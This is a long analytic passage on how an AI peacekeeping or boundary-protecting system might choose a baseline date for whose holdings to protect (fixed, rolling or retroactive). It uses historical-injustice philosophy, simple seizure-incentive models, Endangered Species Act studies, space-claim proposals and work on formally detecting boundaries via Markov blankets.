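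The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* adds that supersession may be partial or temporary. If rain refills F's old waterhole, G's right to exclude F could return. An AI that followed this view would have to remember the old boundary while protecting the new arrangement.

Critics say that Waldron's argument rewards injustice that lasts long enough. He replies that the prospect of supersession is never a reason to let an injustice stand, and may be a reason to stop it sooner. He also rejects denying people what justice now requires as a way to deter future wrongdoers, and compares doing so to hanging an innocent man as a warning to others. This reply is less helpful to AI designers, because people will know the rule in advance and can plan around it.

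### Claimants who owe their existence to the wrong

Most people who might claim under a very old baseline would not exist if the wrong had not happened. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that almost any policy affects who has children together and when, and so which people are born. Cowen applies this to the Maori. Without the land thefts, different Maori would have been born, so the thefts made no Maori alive today worse off. Taken literally, the comparison gives them no compensation. Cowen concludes that people's sense of injustice must be partly about distribution, as well as harm to particular individuals.

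One reply defines harm differently. Under a threshold definition described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a wrong harms people if it causes them to fall below a certain standard of well-being, even if they would not have existed without it. This can justify helping a descendant of slaves who is still poor because of slavery, but not one who is prosperous.

The philosopher George Sher offers another reply. Suppose Ana has a son in year 7 whom she would not have had if Ben had not seized her plots in year 5. The seizure did not make the son worse off, because without it he would never have lived. But Ben also failed to return the plots in year 8, when the son already existed and would have benefited. The same argument works for each later generation, though it may weaken as people's circumstances come to depend more on their own choices and those of their parents.

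A claim to land could also pass from parent to child like any other property, in which case the child would not need to show harm. Cowen doubts this because Ana might have sold the plots and spent the money, so in his view her son has lost a windfall rather than something that was his by right. Cowen would generally end claims of right with the victims' generation, but might make exceptions where the theft leaves descendants without basic necessities or where the victim was a tribe that still exists.

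Tribes and states can outlive their members, but they also change. Cowen notes that today's Navajo have a different culture and form of government from the Navajo of two centuries ago. Luoma and Moore consider the descendants of the Mercians, who had a kingdom in early medieval England. If these descendants have no common political identity and no wish to govern themselves, ancestry alone gives them no claim to territory.

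A retroactive baseline set within living memory avoids most of these problems, because many of the people who lost land are still alive to reclaim it.

### Earlier wrongs behind every date

Whatever date is chosen, other wrongs will have come before it, and few land titles anywhere would remain valid after a full inquiry. The Hopi say that the Navajo stole their lands, so Cowen asks whether a US government that returned land to the Navajo should also return some Navajo property to the Hopi. He sees the same difficulty in eastern Europe, where governments could reverse the injustices of the communist period or go further back and reverse those of the nobles who had virtually enslaved the peasants.

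Suppose that 20 years before year 0, Ana's grandfather stole plots 1 and 2 from Ben's grandfather. A baseline from before that theft would give Ana's family four plots and Ben's family six. Those are also their totals after Ben's seizure in year 5, although the plots are different. Under the earlier baseline, Ben had grounds for a claim but took the wrong land by force.

Any baseline date comes after some earlier wrongs. But this is at least as strong an objection to using the day of deployment, which comes after those same wrongs and more recent ones too. A retroactive baseline can correct some wrongs even if it can't correct all of them.

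Defenders can also choose the date on which a public rule against conquest came into force, such as the one in the United Nations Charter of 1945, because later conquerors knew they were breaking it. But a baseline that protected whoever held territory in late 1945 would leave Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the Soviet Union, which had annexed them in 1940. Different disputes could have different dates, but then every party would have a reason to spend money on influencing the choice.

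### How much to restore

Even if everyone agrees on the date and the wrong, the remedy depends on what the AI restores. Suppose a holding was worth 1 when someone seized it. An AI that restores the original value returns 1. If the holding would have grown at a yearly rate *g*, an AI that restores what the owner would have had after *t* years returns

(1 + *g*)ᵗ

At 5% a year, this is about 11.5 after 50 years.

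| Years since the seizure | Original value | With 3% growth | With 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 19.2 | 131.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 369.4 | 17,293 |

Cowen calculates that a loss of $1 billion 200 years ago grows to $369.4 billion at 3% annual interest and $17.3 trillion at 5%. The remedy is about 47 times larger at the higher rate, and nobody can observe which rate the owner would have earned.

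The owner might also have spent part of the growth. If the family had spent three of the five percentage points each year, the holding would be worth only about 2.7 times its original value after 50 years. Cowen writes that after the Second World War, if only one member of a Jewish family of eight had survived, the Norwegian authorities gave that person just one-seventh of the family head's property, because the other heirs would have shared it if the Nazis had not killed them. Under ordinary legal reasoning, the survivor would have inherited all of it.

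Claims can exceed everything there is to distribute. Ben first seized two plots. At 5% annual growth, Ana's claim after 50 years is worth about 22.9 plots at their original value, but the valley has only ten. By some estimates that Cowen cites, Hungary's total national wealth was no greater than the value of the assets confiscated from Hungarian Jews during the war.

A boundary constraint most naturally restores the land itself. The AI can return plots 5 and 6 by moving a line, but to compensate for the lost growth it would have to take property that Ben never stole, perhaps from people who arrived later. Returning only the plots is simpler, though Ben may have built a barn on one of them. Ana would also still get nothing for the harvests she missed.

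### Declining to defend and taking back

A retroactive baseline has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the AI only declines to defend what people wrongly gained after the reference date. In the strong form, it takes those gains back.

Under the weak form, with a baseline of year 0 and a transfer rule, the AI protects Cleo's two plots but doesn't stop Ana from walking back onto plot 5. If the AI didn't protect plot 5 at all, a stranger could take it from Ben as easily as Ana could, so a better version would protect the plot against everyone except Ana.

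The AI must also decide whether to allow violence on the plot. If it still protects everyone's body, Ben can stay where he is and Ana may have no way to remove him. If it does not, they can fight over the land. Between states, standing aside could mean allowing a war over a disputed province, which a night watchman is supposed to prevent.

The strong form returns the plots to Ana, but the AI has to cross boundaries that people now live behind. In Critch's account, a boundary exists wherever something actually separates an inside from an outside. If Ben's children sleep in a house on plot 5, its walls are as much a boundary as those of any other house. To restore the old line, the AI may have to enter the house and carry the children out, even though it is also supposed to protect their bodies. With a baseline of 1840, it might have to do this across most of New Zealand's South Island.

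*Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, a libertarian essay on Nozick's principle, supports more caution. It argues that the duty to put old wrongs right does not carry the same weight as the duty to respect property in the first place. It also stresses the position of innocent people who acquire stolen property because the thieves have covered their tracks. On this view, it is more important for the AI not to steal than to return what others stole.

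Cowen imagines a thief who steals a duck and sells it to an innocent buyer. He thinks moral intuition favours taking the money from the thief over taking the duck from the buyer. Similarly, if Ben had sold plot 5 to someone who knew nothing of its history, the AI could make Ben compensate Ana and leave the buyer in place. This remedy only works if Ben is alive and has enough money.

The strong form resembles offsetting, except that the AI undoes other people's acts rather than its own. An agent that opened a door has a special responsibility to close it, but the AI did not take Ana's land, so its authority to take the land back must come from the people who set its rules. Those who expect to lose their holdings will probably oppose such a rule, and if they include a great power, they may be able to block the treaty.

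### Forged deeds and burnt archives

If an AI relies on old records to decide who gets land, people have a reason to forge them. Suppose a plot is worth $100,000 and a forged deed would raise the forger's chance of getting it by ten percentage points. The forgery is worth $10,000 on average, before its costs and any punishment. Forgery is especially attractive if the AI checks records poorly but enforces them perfectly.

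The best way to cheat depends on what the AI does when evidence is missing. If it leaves the land with the present holder, Ben gains by burning the register that names Ana as the owner of plots 5 and 6. If it favours claimants, people have more reason to forge claims, especially against families who have lost their papers.

Cowen warns that if tribes carry claims from one generation to the next, aggressors have an incentive to destroy all traces of a tribe. If only surviving groups could reclaim land, an attacker would gain most by leaving no survivors. Cowen also points out that if heirs could reclaim stolen land but receive nothing for a parent's torture, oppressors would have a reason to torture people instead of taking their land.

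Honest claimants may also need years of work to prove their claims. Federal recognition gives Native American tribes access to subsidised loans, housing and scholarships. The US Department of the Interior said the Chicora-Waccamaw tribe of South Carolina had ceased to exist in the eighteenth century. The tribe's chief disagreed and submitted a petition of several hundred pages, based on five years of work. An AI would have to distinguish petitions like his from well-funded forgeries.

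With a fixed baseline, the parties can copy the map in advance. A retroactive baseline depends on surviving records, some of which may be held by people with a stake in the result. The designers could copy the archives before proposing a date, but anyone who wanted to alter them would already have had warning from public discussion of a retroactive rule. The weak form makes forgery less useful, since a successful forger would still have to take the land without the AI's help.

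## What each baseline rewards people for seizing, and when

People who can see a baseline coming can profit by forging a deed or by seizing the land itself before the rule takes effect. A small model with illustrative numbers shows that whether seizing the land is profitable depends on the baseline.

### A model of seizure

Seizing a plot costs 3. The plot is worth 10 to the person who seizes it if the seizure lasts, and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it lasts, then

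expected gain = 10*p* − 3

so a seizure pays whenever *p* is above 0.3.

Suppose everyone knows that an AI with a fixed baseline will start work on 1 January and defend whatever each person possesses that day. If Ben seizes an unguarded plot in December, he gains 7, because the AI will defend his hold on it. If he tries in January and the AI always stops him, he loses 3.

A rule meant to prevent seizures can cause them, and this one might have caused the December seizure. If Ana has friends who would probably help her recover the plot, a seizure might have only a 20% chance of lasting. Without the AI, Ben would then expect to lose 1 by seizing the plot, so he would stay at home. Once he knows that he only has to hold it until New Year's Day, he expects to gain 7.

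Under a rolling baseline, Ben also gains 7 from the December seizure. After the AI starts, a seizure lasts if the AI fails to stop it, because the rule then protects the new holder. Ben can expect to gain from a later seizure whenever the chance of failure is above 0.3. A good night watchman would fail less often than that overall, but Ben can choose when to act. If the AI usually stops 95% of seizures but only half of them during a power cut, he can wait for a power cut and expect to gain 2.

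Under a retroactive baseline with a duty to restore, the AI returns anything that people seized after the reference date. They keep such a seizure only if someone later moves the reference date past it, so seizing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 0.3. People still keep what they seized before the reference date. But if the designers choose a date that has already passed when they announce the rule, nobody can rush to seize things before it.

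| Baseline | Seizure just before the AI starts | Seizure after the AI starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a duty to defend | gains 7 | loses 3 if the AI always stops it |
| Rolling, with a duty to defend | gains 7 | pays if the chance that the AI fails is above 0.3 |
| Retroactive, with a duty to restore | pays if the chance that the date moves past it is above 0.3 | as before the start, but the AI must also fail to stop it |

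The model assumes that a temporary seizure is worth nothing, which makes the retroactive baseline look like a stronger deterrent than it is. Suppose instead that a plot yields a harvest worth 1 each year for ten years. Ben seized plots 5 and 6 in year 5. If the AI returns them to Ana in year 10, he has had five harvests from each and is still 2 ahead on each plot. Returning the land deters only seizures made less than three years before the AI starts. To deter earlier ones, the AI would also have to make Ben pay for the harvests.

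### How a duty to restore changes the fixed case

Now suppose that the AI has a fixed baseline and sometimes fails to stop a seizure. Ben takes a plot in March, but the map still lists it as Ana's. Without a duty to restore the plot, the AI leaves him there, but it won't stop Ana from taking it back. If she succeeds half the time, Ben gains on average from the seizure only if the AI's chance of failure is above 0.6. Under a rolling baseline the threshold is 0.3, because the AI would stop Ana from retaking the plot.

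A duty to restore gives the AI a second chance. Let *f* be the chance that it fails to stop a seizure and *s* the chance that it later returns the plot. Leaving out Ana's own efforts,

expected gain = 10 · *f* · (1 − *s*) − 3

If *s* is at least 0.7, seizing a plot is never profitable, even if the AI doesn't stop every seizure. Waiting for a power cut no longer helps Ben much, because the AI can return the plot when the power comes back. But if each harvest is worth 1 and the AI takes more than three years to return the plot, Ben makes a profit before he leaves.

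The duty does nothing to discourage seizures in December. It even makes them safer, because if Ana retakes her plot in February, the AI gives it back to Ben.

### A contest over the date

A retroactive baseline makes the choice of date valuable. In the valley, a reference date of year 0 gives plots 5 and 6 to Ana, and a date of year 6 gives them to Ben. The plots are worth 10 each, or 20 together, so Ana and Ben both have reason to spend money on lawyers, historians and lobbyists.

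Economists often use a lottery to model such contests, following Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If Ana spends *a* and Ben spends *b*, her expected gain is

20 · *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

She should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to her expected winnings, which happens when

20 · *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1

Ben faces the same problem, so they spend equal amounts. Setting *b* equal to *a* gives 20 / 4*a* = 1, so each spends 5. Each has an even chance of winning 20 and expects a net gain of 5. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. If Ben spends 5, Ana expects about 4.9 whether she spends 4 or 6. Together they spend 10, half the value of the land, to decide who gets it.

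The total waste rises with the number of claimants. If *n* equally placed parties compete and one of them takes everything, together they spend 20 · (*n* − 1) / *n*, which is 18 for ten parties.

The contest over the date also affects whether Ben would seize the plots at all. Seizing both costs him 6 and the contest costs another 5, for an even chance of gaining 20, so he expects to lose 1 and should leave the land alone. If he seized the plots long ago, he has already spent the 6 and expects to gain 5 from the contest. The fiercest disputes may therefore be over old seizures that nobody made with an AI in mind.

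In this model, who actually owned the plots does not affect the result. If the panel gave weight to evidence, Ben would gain less from spending, unless he had burnt the register.

A fixed baseline creates a smaller conflict, which is about when the AI starts. Someone halfway through seizing something wants the start delayed, while someone who has just finished wants the AI to start at once.

### Forest owners who cut early

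Nobody has deployed an AI with a boundary constraint, so the evidence comes from other rules that people could anticipate. Economists have closely studied one such rule, the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. It forbids killing protected animals, and officials and courts have interpreted it as also forbidding damage to their habitat. But the habitat ban applies only where the animals live, so an owner of suitable forest can cut it until a protected bird moves in.

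*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners in North Carolina cut their trees early to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required private landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres per colony. Estimated losses of timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony.

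Their model has the same structure as the seizure model. An owner cuts early if

chance of restrictions × loss from restrictions > cost of cutting early

The chance of restrictions is the chance that woodpeckers arrive, multiplied by the chance that officials find them. The loss is the value of the timber minus what the owner could still earn from the standing forest, for example by selling pine needles as garden mulch.

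The study used 1,199 private plots that government foresters surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of them in that period. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and allowed for the age, species and value of the trees, the productivity of the site and the type of owner. For a 50-year-old stand, the predicted chance of harvest was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies.

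Owners near many woodpeckers also cut younger trees. An increase from 7 colonies to 171 lowered the average age at harvest by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had made large changes than that everyone had made a small one. One well-known owner, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80. Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine to avoid restrictions. Under ideal conditions, that pine might have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

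The result for colonies within five miles points the same way but is not statistically significant, perhaps because restrictions already barred the owners of some of the closest plots from cutting. The study also compares different places, so something else about areas with many woodpeckers could explain part of the gap.

In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang found that landowners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands at once. Byl (2015) estimated in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* that North Carolina owners were 25% more likely to harvest mature pine if woodpeckers lived nearby.

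But the effect may not have lasted. A draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), again found early cutting in the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s. Rule changes might explain this. In 1992 officials drafted guidance that roughly halved the acreage of old pine required for each colony, and in 1995 they introduced agreements that protected cooperative owners from further restrictions.

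Early cutting also makes sense only where the restrictions are expensive. In *The Cost of Species Protection*, Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025) compared plots across the United States and found no evidence that the Act affected building permits. They concluded that it had probably reduced the value of very few plots, although they did not rule out large effects in a few tight land markets. By contrast, the economist Max Tabarrok estimated that each additional protected species cuts local housing permits by about 10%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Endangered Species Act Reduces Housing* (2026). Both studies concern building under the Act's restrictions, not clearing in advance of them.

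The forest studies support one part of the seizure model, that some people act before a protective rule binds them if they expect it to be costly. They are weak evidence of how many people would seize land before an AI started work. The forest owners were legally cutting their own trees and met no resistance, while Ben would have to take land from someone who might fight back. The stakes could also be much higher with an AI, because a seizure it defended might last as long as the AI did.

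The owners destroyed what the law would have protected, but took nothing from anyone, which also suggests a danger that the model does not cover. A government that expected an AI to defend a minority's territory might similarly drive the minority out before the baseline date.

### When the rush comes

When people rush to act before a restriction depends on how much they know about its date. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, consider landowners who may lose the right to build. If they know that they will lose it on a particular day or not at all, any who build early wait until the last day, because waiting saves interest and lets them see how land prices develop. If they could lose it at any time, they start earlier.

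In their model, an owner builds once the finished property would be worth

β / (β − 1) × building cost

where β rises with the interest rate and with the yearly risk of losing the right to build. Suppose interest is 5%, rents grow by 2% a year on average and their volatility is 10%. With no risk of losing the right, β is 2, so the owner waits until the property would be worth twice what it costs to build. A 5% yearly risk raises β to about 3.2 and lowers the threshold to about 1.45 times the cost.

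List and colleagues then looked at more than 60,000 plots near Tucson, Arizona, where officials had drawn a map of critical habitat for a small owl. Owners developed land inside the mapped area about a year earlier than similar land outside it, and development sped up just after events likely to alarm them. Undeveloped plots inside the area also lost value when officials published the map. The 2006 draft describes these results as preliminary.

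A similar calculation applies to Ben. Suppose he gains 7 by seizing a plot now and 7.7 by waiting a year, because he has to guard it for less time. If the AI starts before he acts, he gets nothing. With a chance *h* that it starts during the year, waiting is better only if

7.7 · (1 − *h*) > 7

which requires *h* to be below about 9%. If he knew the AI would not start for two years, he would wait. Since nobody can say exactly when engineers will finish a powerful AI, a fixed baseline could start a rush years before deployment.

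A long public debate also gives people time to act. In the spring of 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months, as Lueck and Michael reported in 2003. If the new rules had covered everything drained since the day before the proposal, the owners would have gained nothing by hurrying. A retroactive baseline for an AI could set its reference date the same way, just before the first serious proposal. It would need a credible promise never to move the date later, or people would keep seizing land in the hope of an amendment.

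### Targets that follow past behaviour

A rolling baseline rewards successful seizures and discourages people from being generous with what they hold. Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. In a planned economy, a factory manager might earn a bonus for exceeding the production target. If planners respond by raising the next target, the manager has a reason to hold output back.

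Suppose the manager earns 1 for each unit above the target, and each new target closes a fraction λ of the gap between the old target and actual output. At a yearly interest rate *r*, the lasting value of producing one extra unit this year is

*r* / (*r* + λ)

With a fixed target, λ is 0 and the extra unit of output is worth the full 1 to the manager. If planners close half the gap between target and output each year and interest is 10%, the extra unit is worth only about 0.17, because the manager loses the rest through higher targets later.

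Suppose Ben offers Ana a rent of 1 to use plot 1 in the valley for a season. Under a rolling baseline based on possession, the AI would protect his hold on the plot if he refused to leave. Ana would lose land worth 10, so renting it out is worthwhile only if the chance that he stays is below 10%. Under a fixed baseline, she is still the owner on the map, so she can rent it out safely. A state that invited a neighbour's army in for an exercise could face the same problem under a rolling baseline.

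The Endangered Species Act creates a ratchet of this kind. An owner who lets pines grow old enough to attract woodpeckers may lose the right to cut them. Safe-harbor agreements remove much of this risk by giving each owner a fixed baseline. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Safe Harbor Agreements*, an owner who improves habitat may return the land to its starting condition when the agreement ends. Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, found that owners who joined were 7 to 13 percentage points less likely to harvest timber. Byl compared them with similar owners who stayed out, but because joining is voluntary, the two groups may still have differed in their attitudes toward woodpeckers.

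These cases involve bonuses and timber, so they cannot show how large the ratchet effect would be under an AI. But they suggest that a rolling baseline should treat a loan differently from a transfer, which again requires the AI to record what people agreed to.

### Grabbing wealth before AGI

A fixed date can reward legal acquisitions as well as seizures. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 essay, makes this argument about AGI. It responds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which people receive claims to distant galaxies and can sell them for assets on Earth. Wealth from before AGI then becomes permanent ownership of much of space.

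The essay argues that if people believe "the music stops at AGI and you keep whatever you're holding", they will take reckless risks and oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains. Its evidence that this is already happening is thin and consists mainly of jokes about escaping a "permanent underclass". According to the essay, the scenario acknowledges a related danger, that people who expect to divide the future by bargaining power will spend the crucial period improving their positions when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

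One remedy is to put less at stake on any single date. The scenario includes the option of distributing 10% of space resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. The essay proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first and leaving each more distant shell to a later civic process or competition. In the seizure model, if the first date settled only a tenth of a prize worth 10, nobody would give up 3 to seize a share worth 1.

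One reader pointed out that people could clone themselves to collect more shares in later rounds, and the essay's author suggested counting all clones as one person. The winners of early rounds could also use their gains to win later ones, so the rules would need to correct for this.

### Claims to space

Nobody holds a distant galaxy yet, which is a problem for all three baselines. A fixed or retroactive baseline would assign it to no one, so an AI that only protected boundaries would have no reason to stop anyone from taking it. A rolling baseline would protect whoever arrived first. In the seizure model, someone who took an unowned resource would still gain 7 after the AI had started work. The reader who suggested falling back on present property rights in Neyman's proposal found it hard to see an equivalent for unclaimed resources.

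Neyman therefore gives his peacekeeping AI a separate rule against premature claims to space. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. He thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for people alive now or in the future and did not understand how much they were giving away.

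For the same reasons, Neyman would not let a country such as Singapore use money or natural resources to buy a large part of the reachable universe today. If Singapore sent out probes to settle its share, the night watchman would stop them. Unlike a boundary constraint, this rule can block a deal that every government has agreed to. He thinks parts of space should become available over time but has not worked out how.

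Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) considers what happens once settlers leave. If settlers may keep whatever they can reach and defend, they have a reason to race. They might burn much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster, and those who cared only about acquiring resources could spread furthest. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be, since it may be hard to harvest a star so quickly. The lottery contest gives a sense of the worst case, since ten equal racers competing for a prize of 10 would together spend 9 to win it.

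Punishing racers afterwards would not work well, because news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxies. Forethought instead proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry its own night-watchman ASI. It would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and would stop new probes that lacked a copy of it or broke agreed rules against racing. Forethought does not specify those rules.

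The plan also has serious drawbacks. The AIs would have to monitor large industrial sites, a shared bug could affect every colony, and a badly chosen rule might last a very long time. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, and would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the AIs would enforce only a narrow code.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests starting with smaller restrictions. A treaty could require international approval for claims outside the solar system, or take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments rarely discuss such rules because they think large-scale settlement is decades away. An advocate might be able to add a clause to a new treaty without much resistance now, because no country is close enough to making a claim to fight for it.

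## Whether an AI can identify the boundaries of a given date

The seizure model assumed that an AI knows who held each plot on the date its rule refers to. Under a fixed baseline, the AI needs a record of the boundaries on deployment day and some way to track each one as people and things move. Under a rolling baseline, it has to keep identifying the current boundaries but doesn't need to know where they used to be. Under a retroactive baseline, it has to work out where boundaries stood before it existed from the records and traces that survive.

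### Critch's measure of infiltration

Critch's mathematical definition starts with the state of the whole world at time *t*. He assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present one, and splits each state into four parts that together cover everything exactly once:

- *V* is the interior, which he calls the viscera.
- *A* is the active boundary, the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls.
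- *P* is the passive boundary, the part that the environment mainly controls.
- *E* is the environment.

For a person, *V* includes the brain, *A* includes speech and movement, and *P* includes the eyes and the sense of touch. If the boundary were perfect, the environment could affect the interior only through *P*, and the interior could affect the environment only through *A*. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the inward leak and calls it infiltration:

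Infil(φ) = Agg over all *t* ≥ 0 of Mut( (*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁) ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Mut is conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer who already knew the present interior and both parts of the boundary would learn about the next interior and active boundary from the present environment. Agg combines the amounts from all time steps into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. A matching formula measures exfiltration, the outward leak, which would include mind-reading.

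Suppose there is an even chance that a burglar is outside Ana's house. If he can affect the house only by ringing the bell, an observer who knows whether the bell rang learns nothing more about the interior by finding out whether he is there, so infiltration is zero. If he would come through the wall without ringing, finding out whether he is there gives the observer one bit of information about the interior.

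If this can happen on only one night in a hundred, the average is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. After another thousand safe nights, the average is below 0.001 but the maximum is still 1. The choice of Agg therefore determines how long an old crossing counts, and Critch does not specify which to use. He also starts counting at *t* = 0 without tying that moment to the deployment of an AI.

### The grasshopper objection

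Critch's boundary is an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside.

A blanket is usually defined as a fixed set of variables, and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that living things move. Suppose a model's variables describe small regions of space at particular moments, and a grasshopper in it may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket that covers both possible hops also contains empty air, while one that covers only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer covers it once it hops.

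Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits the general argument to Sam Eisenstat. Something that stays still or follows a predictable path can have a Markov blanket, but almost anything worth calling an agent responds to its surroundings, so nobody can say in advance which regions an agent such as a grasshopper will occupy. Waiting to see where it goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. The designer could instead give the model one variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, but would then have to locate the grasshopper by some means other than a blanket.

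John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that this argument covers only blankets that cut through a causal graph. More generally, a blanket can be any quantity that, once known, makes the inside and outside independent. An animal's skin temperature and the light falling on its skin, wherever the skin is, could form part of such a quantity. Demski accepted the reply and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

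The reply left some problems unsolved. Wentworth agreed that the simplest set-up lacks an account of where the agent is. Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, because a blanket that doesn't come from a causal graph may lose useful properties. Demski guessed that these properties include the difference between inputs and outputs, which Critch needs for his passive and active boundaries.

The exchange affects what the snapshot for a fixed baseline should contain. If the snapshot listed the regions of space that Ana's body occupied in year 10, the AI would stop protecting her as soon as she moved out of them. The entry has to be "Ana's body, wherever it is", and the AI needs a way to find her. Her plots are easier because they don't move.

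### Following the same thing through time

In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes a test for whether a later thing continues an earlier one. It applies to cellular automata, simulated grids where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the cells around it. A lineage is a chain of regions, one for each time step. The contents of consecutive regions must determine each other up to a few bits, and if someone altered an earlier region, it must be possible to recover the alteration from the later ones. The contents can change completely over many steps, as long as they change gradually.

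Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time and later build a second ship from the old planks. Before the work starts, an alteration to the ship would carry through to both later ships. Once the old planks are in storage, altering them affects only the rebuilt ship, and altering the hull affects only the repaired one. The original has split in two, and on this account there is no further answer to which ship is the original. An AI with a fixed baseline would face the same problem if a company on its list split in two. It could trace both companies back to the entry, but could not tell from their lineage which one inherits the protection.

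The test can also distinguish exact copies, because changing one need not affect the other. Digital people might need this, since two of them could have identical contents.

The work is still theoretical, and Doubrovinski has not yet constructed an automaton in which the method identifies what lies inside a membrane. If the membrane is an ordinary state of the cells, random changes almost always break it. If the automaton's rule makes the membrane unbreakable, an observer can find the enclosed region just by checking which cells affect each other. A useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself.

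### Detecting boundaries that move

A rolling baseline requires the AI to detect boundaries reliably, but not to know whether today's boundary is the same one as yesterday's. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. Because every element has its own Markov blanket, a huge number of labellings are possible. The algorithm favours those that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

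Beck and Ramstead tested it on four simulated systems. The table shows the main results for three of them.

| System | Object | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | the swinging balls | balls that briefly pick up speed in a collision |
| Newton's cradle, second result | the ball swinging on one side | the stationary balls |
| Flame travelling along a fuse | the burning zone | its front and back edges |
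| Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically between two loops | the point while it is near one loop | the point while it crosses between loops |

In Newton's cradle, five hanging balls pass momentum along the row. An earlier method that used static blankets always chose an object centred on the middle ball, whichever balls were moving. The new algorithm followed the motion. In the fuse simulation, it also tracked the flame until the flame went out.

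The fourth system was a cell-like structure that forms from a random soup of particles. The algorithm used five of a possible eleven objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures resembling flagella, its label changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels. These label changes would be acceptable under a rolling baseline, but an AI carrying a snapshot forward might conclude that the membrane on its list had disappeared.

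The two results for Newton's cradle are a more serious problem, because both are sensible descriptions but they would give an AI different boundaries to protect. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the result with the best statistical score. On the fuse, some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part as the object. The score measures how well a labelling explains the data, and Beck and Ramstead do not give the labels any deeper significance. A high score is therefore not evidence that an object deserves protection.

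They also warn against using this version for prediction, because it assumes that systems behave linearly and its labels soon become uninformative without new observations. An AI that relied on it would soon be guessing who was in a town it could no longer observe.

Boundaries are especially difficult to identify at moments of change. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) describes a method that uses Markov blankets to divide a record into periods with different causal patterns. The experiments used artificial data and measurements from IT systems, with only two or three periods in each record. Even so, the method had difficulty assigning moments at the transitions between periods. An AI protecting territory would most need an accurate answer at such moments, for example on the day a front line moves.

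### Boundaries that nobody tested

Even a complete record of the past may not show where its boundaries were. Doubrovinski proves this for cellular automata using two rules. Each cell holds two bits. One rule never changes anything, while the other keeps the first bits in place and moves the second bits one cell to the right at each step. If all the second bits start at zero, neither automaton ever appears to change, so their records are identical.

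Suppose the first bits contain two copies of the same pattern, one to the left of the other. Under the first rule, changing the left copy never affects the right one, while under the second, part of the change eventually reaches it. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the two copies are separate.

A complete film of the valley in year 0 might show that nobody entered Ana's field, but not whether her fence could have kept anyone out or whether anyone wanted to get in.

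A footnote in Demski's post leads to a related difficulty. In a model that already contains every fact about the world, any set of variables is a Markov blanket, because there is nothing left to learn. If an AI is certain that a burglar came through Ana's wall, learning that he had been standing behind it adds no information, so Critch's formula gives an infiltration of zero. To recognise the burglary as a crossing, the AI has to consider what else could have happened.

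The same problem could affect present boundaries if the AI knows enough. Lakin suggests in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that the concept of a boundary breaks down for an observer who can scan someone's brain in detail and simulate it. Designers would therefore have to choose φ carefully rather than use whatever the AI believes.

Knowledge of how things work can fill some of the gaps. Anyone who knows the rules of Doubrovinski's two automata can calculate what an alteration would do. An AI that knows the height and materials of a fence from year 0 can estimate whom the fence would have stopped. Estimating whether a vanished government could have held a province would be much harder.

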